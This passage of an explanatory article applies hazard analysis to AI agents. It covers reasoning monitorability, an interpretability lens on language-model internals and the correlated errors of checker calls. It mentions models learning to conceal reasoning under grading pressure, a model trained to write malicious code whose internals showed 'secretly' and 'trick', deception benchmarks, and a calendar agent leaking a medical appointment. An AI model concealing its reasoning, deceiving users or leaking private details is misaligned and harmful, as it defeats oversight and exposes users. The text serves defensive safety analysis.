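A team could write an intent for the reasoning, such as "mention everything that affects the next tool call". Enforcing it is difficult because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks complete may learn to produce acceptable text while its decisions stay the same. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, and it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment.

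Written reasoning passes the third test only for tasks that the model can't do without it. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with reasoning switched off, including some that require an immediate numerical answer, with no room for working in the output. It cites AISI evaluations suggesting that the tasks such a model can manage without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer that setting to users. But even a much weaker model could copy the title of a medical appointment into an email without any reasoning, so the calendar agent's worst leak could have happened without passing through this node.

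Changes in architecture could make a model's reasoning more opaque. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

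For now, a team that can read the model's reasoning should record it, because a suspicious sentence is useful evidence. It should give much less weight to an innocent explanation in the reasoning.

### Structures found by interpretability researchers

To work out what a trained network computes, some interpretability researchers break its internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to a concept such as a place or a grammatical role. They then trace how the features affect one another and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. Like a recorded tool-call graph, an attribution graph covers a single input, but there is no declared graph to compare it with because nobody drew one beforehand.

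A more general candidate for a node comes from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer l they computed

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

The derivative measures how much a small change in the residual stream at layer l would alter the stream at the final layer, from which the model produces its next word. Averaging over 1,000 prompts and many positions removes the effect of any one context and keeps the general tendency to output a word. Applying Jₗ to the stream during a run gives a ranked list of words the model is poised to output. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, and the *J-space* is the set of patterns it can describe using about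 25 words at a time.

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

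This is the closest thing so far to the stored value that an engineer can inspect in a brake controller. In the case of the email about the medical appointment, if "relative" appeared in the lens while the model was writing to Bob, researchers could replace it with "client" and see whether the disclosure stopped. If it did, that would be better evidence of a wrong belief than the model's own explanation.

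The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's internal activity, but variance is a poor measure of its importance. The researchers built a separate representation of each middle step and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space, typically 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed. For these questions, most of the information that determined the answer went through the J-space.

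Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, its J-space contained "Spanish", which the researchers replaced with "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence planted in the text. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, the model performed much worse on questions with a middle step, but its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements hardly changed.

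Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space, and a HAZOP team would need that prediction. If the model tells Bob about the appointment because it infers that he is a relative, the inference may well appear in the lens, but perhaps nothing relevant will appear if the model copies the title automatically.

The boundary also depends on measurement. The J-space carries meaningful content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, and the researchers call their judgement of where it ends "somewhat post-hoc". The lens describes only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that a person has to connect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on checking the method outside Anthropic.

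Because training produced the J-space, a team has to write its intent afterwards. The team could write "contains no plan to deceive the user" as the intent and treat certain words as deviations. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such a deviation justifies an alarm, but for a worksheet the team would also need to know how often those words appear in harmless runs and how often they are absent from deceptive ones.

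One of the study's experiments comes closer to designing what a node contains. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On a benchmark where the model summarises agent work that includes a fabricated software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more active in the J-space, and suppressing 176 patterns of this kind raised the score to 0.22. On a second benchmark, about hidden instructions to deceive users, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but suppressing similar patterns raised it only to 0.23.

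Here the developers chose which concepts should be active, then checked that those concepts were active and affected behaviour. That is more of a design intent than any ordinary layer has. They still had to run experiments to find out what the training had done, and on the second benchmark some of the improvement came from elsewhere.

### Several narrow calls in place of one

Engineers can get real interfaces by dividing the job instead of the network. The calendar agent could use four model calls, each with its own context, in something close to a fixed workflow:

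| Call | Receives | Returns | Design intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The user's message | "Move", "cancel" or "other" | Identify what the user wants |
| Planner | The events and the request | An event number and a start time | Choose a free slot that suits the request |
| Writer | The meeting's title and its old and new times | The text of an email | Tell the attendees about the change |
| Checker | The email and the facts given to the writer | "Accept" or "reject" | Reject anything that goes beyond those facts |

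All the lines between these calls pass the three tests. The scaffold carries the data, engineers write the intents, and the code can refuse to send an email that hasn't gone through the checker. The planner sees the medical appointment, but it outputs only an event number and a time, which leaves little room to mention the title. If a developer adds a free-text field for the planner's reasons, the leak becomes possible again.

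The split also adds rows for errors that were previously hidden. For example, a user who wants a new time might write "I can't make noon", and the router might return "cancel". In the single-call agent, this misreading happened inside the model and was visible only as a deleted meeting. Now it is an "other than" deviation at an interface, and the scaffold can check with the user before acting. The planner is still opaque, though, and can still choose a bad time.

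A more serious problem is that all four calls may use the same weights. If the writer treats a private detail as harmless, the checker may do so for the same reason. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can outweigh the gain from combining the agents.

Suppose two calls each make an error in a fraction p of cases, and φ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

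p² + φp(1 − p).

If p = 0.1 and errors are independent (φ = 0), both calls fail in 1% of cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which φ was 0.612. At that value, both calls fail in about 6.5% of cases, so the second call would catch about 35% of the first one's errors, compared with 90% if errors were independent.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured larger multiples when three copies of a model each interpreted the same teammate's behaviour. For the Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often. These copies were all doing the same task. The calendar agent's checker answers a different question from the writer, so their errors may overlap less, but the team would have to test that.

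Using different models reduces shared errors somewhat. Four different Claude models misread a teammate together in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the stronger Opus. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which favours using a checker from another company. It also found that errors correlate more among more accurate models, so upgrading the models for both calls could make their remaining errors more alike.

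Changing the form of the answer slightly reduces how often two wrong answers share the same error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write program specifications either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. On one benchmark, when both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25% of pairs from one language and 22% of pairs from two. On another, the figures were 10% and 6%.

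The way calls communicate can also make them fail together. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents were often more likely to succeed or fail together when they worked in a chain or debated than when they answered separately. It would therefore be sensible to give the checker the email and the facts but not the writer's reasoning, which might lead it to repeat the writer's mistakes.

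Even unrelated models can fail together if they read the same bad data. When the event list has the wrong attendee, both the writer and the checker will approve an email to that person. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rechecking the same data from checking against an independent source. It cites a proof that someone who sees only the checkers' reports can't tell real corroboration from copies of one original error. The worksheet's safeguards column should therefore list each checker's model and data source, and two entries that share either shouldn't count as independent safeguards.

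To measure the overlap, a team needs emails that the writer itself got wrong. Planted errors are unreliable for this because people may plant ones that the checker catches easily. If the writer makes a mistake in 1 email out of 100, collecting 200 mistakes would take about 20,000 emails, and someone other than the checker would have to find the mistakes.
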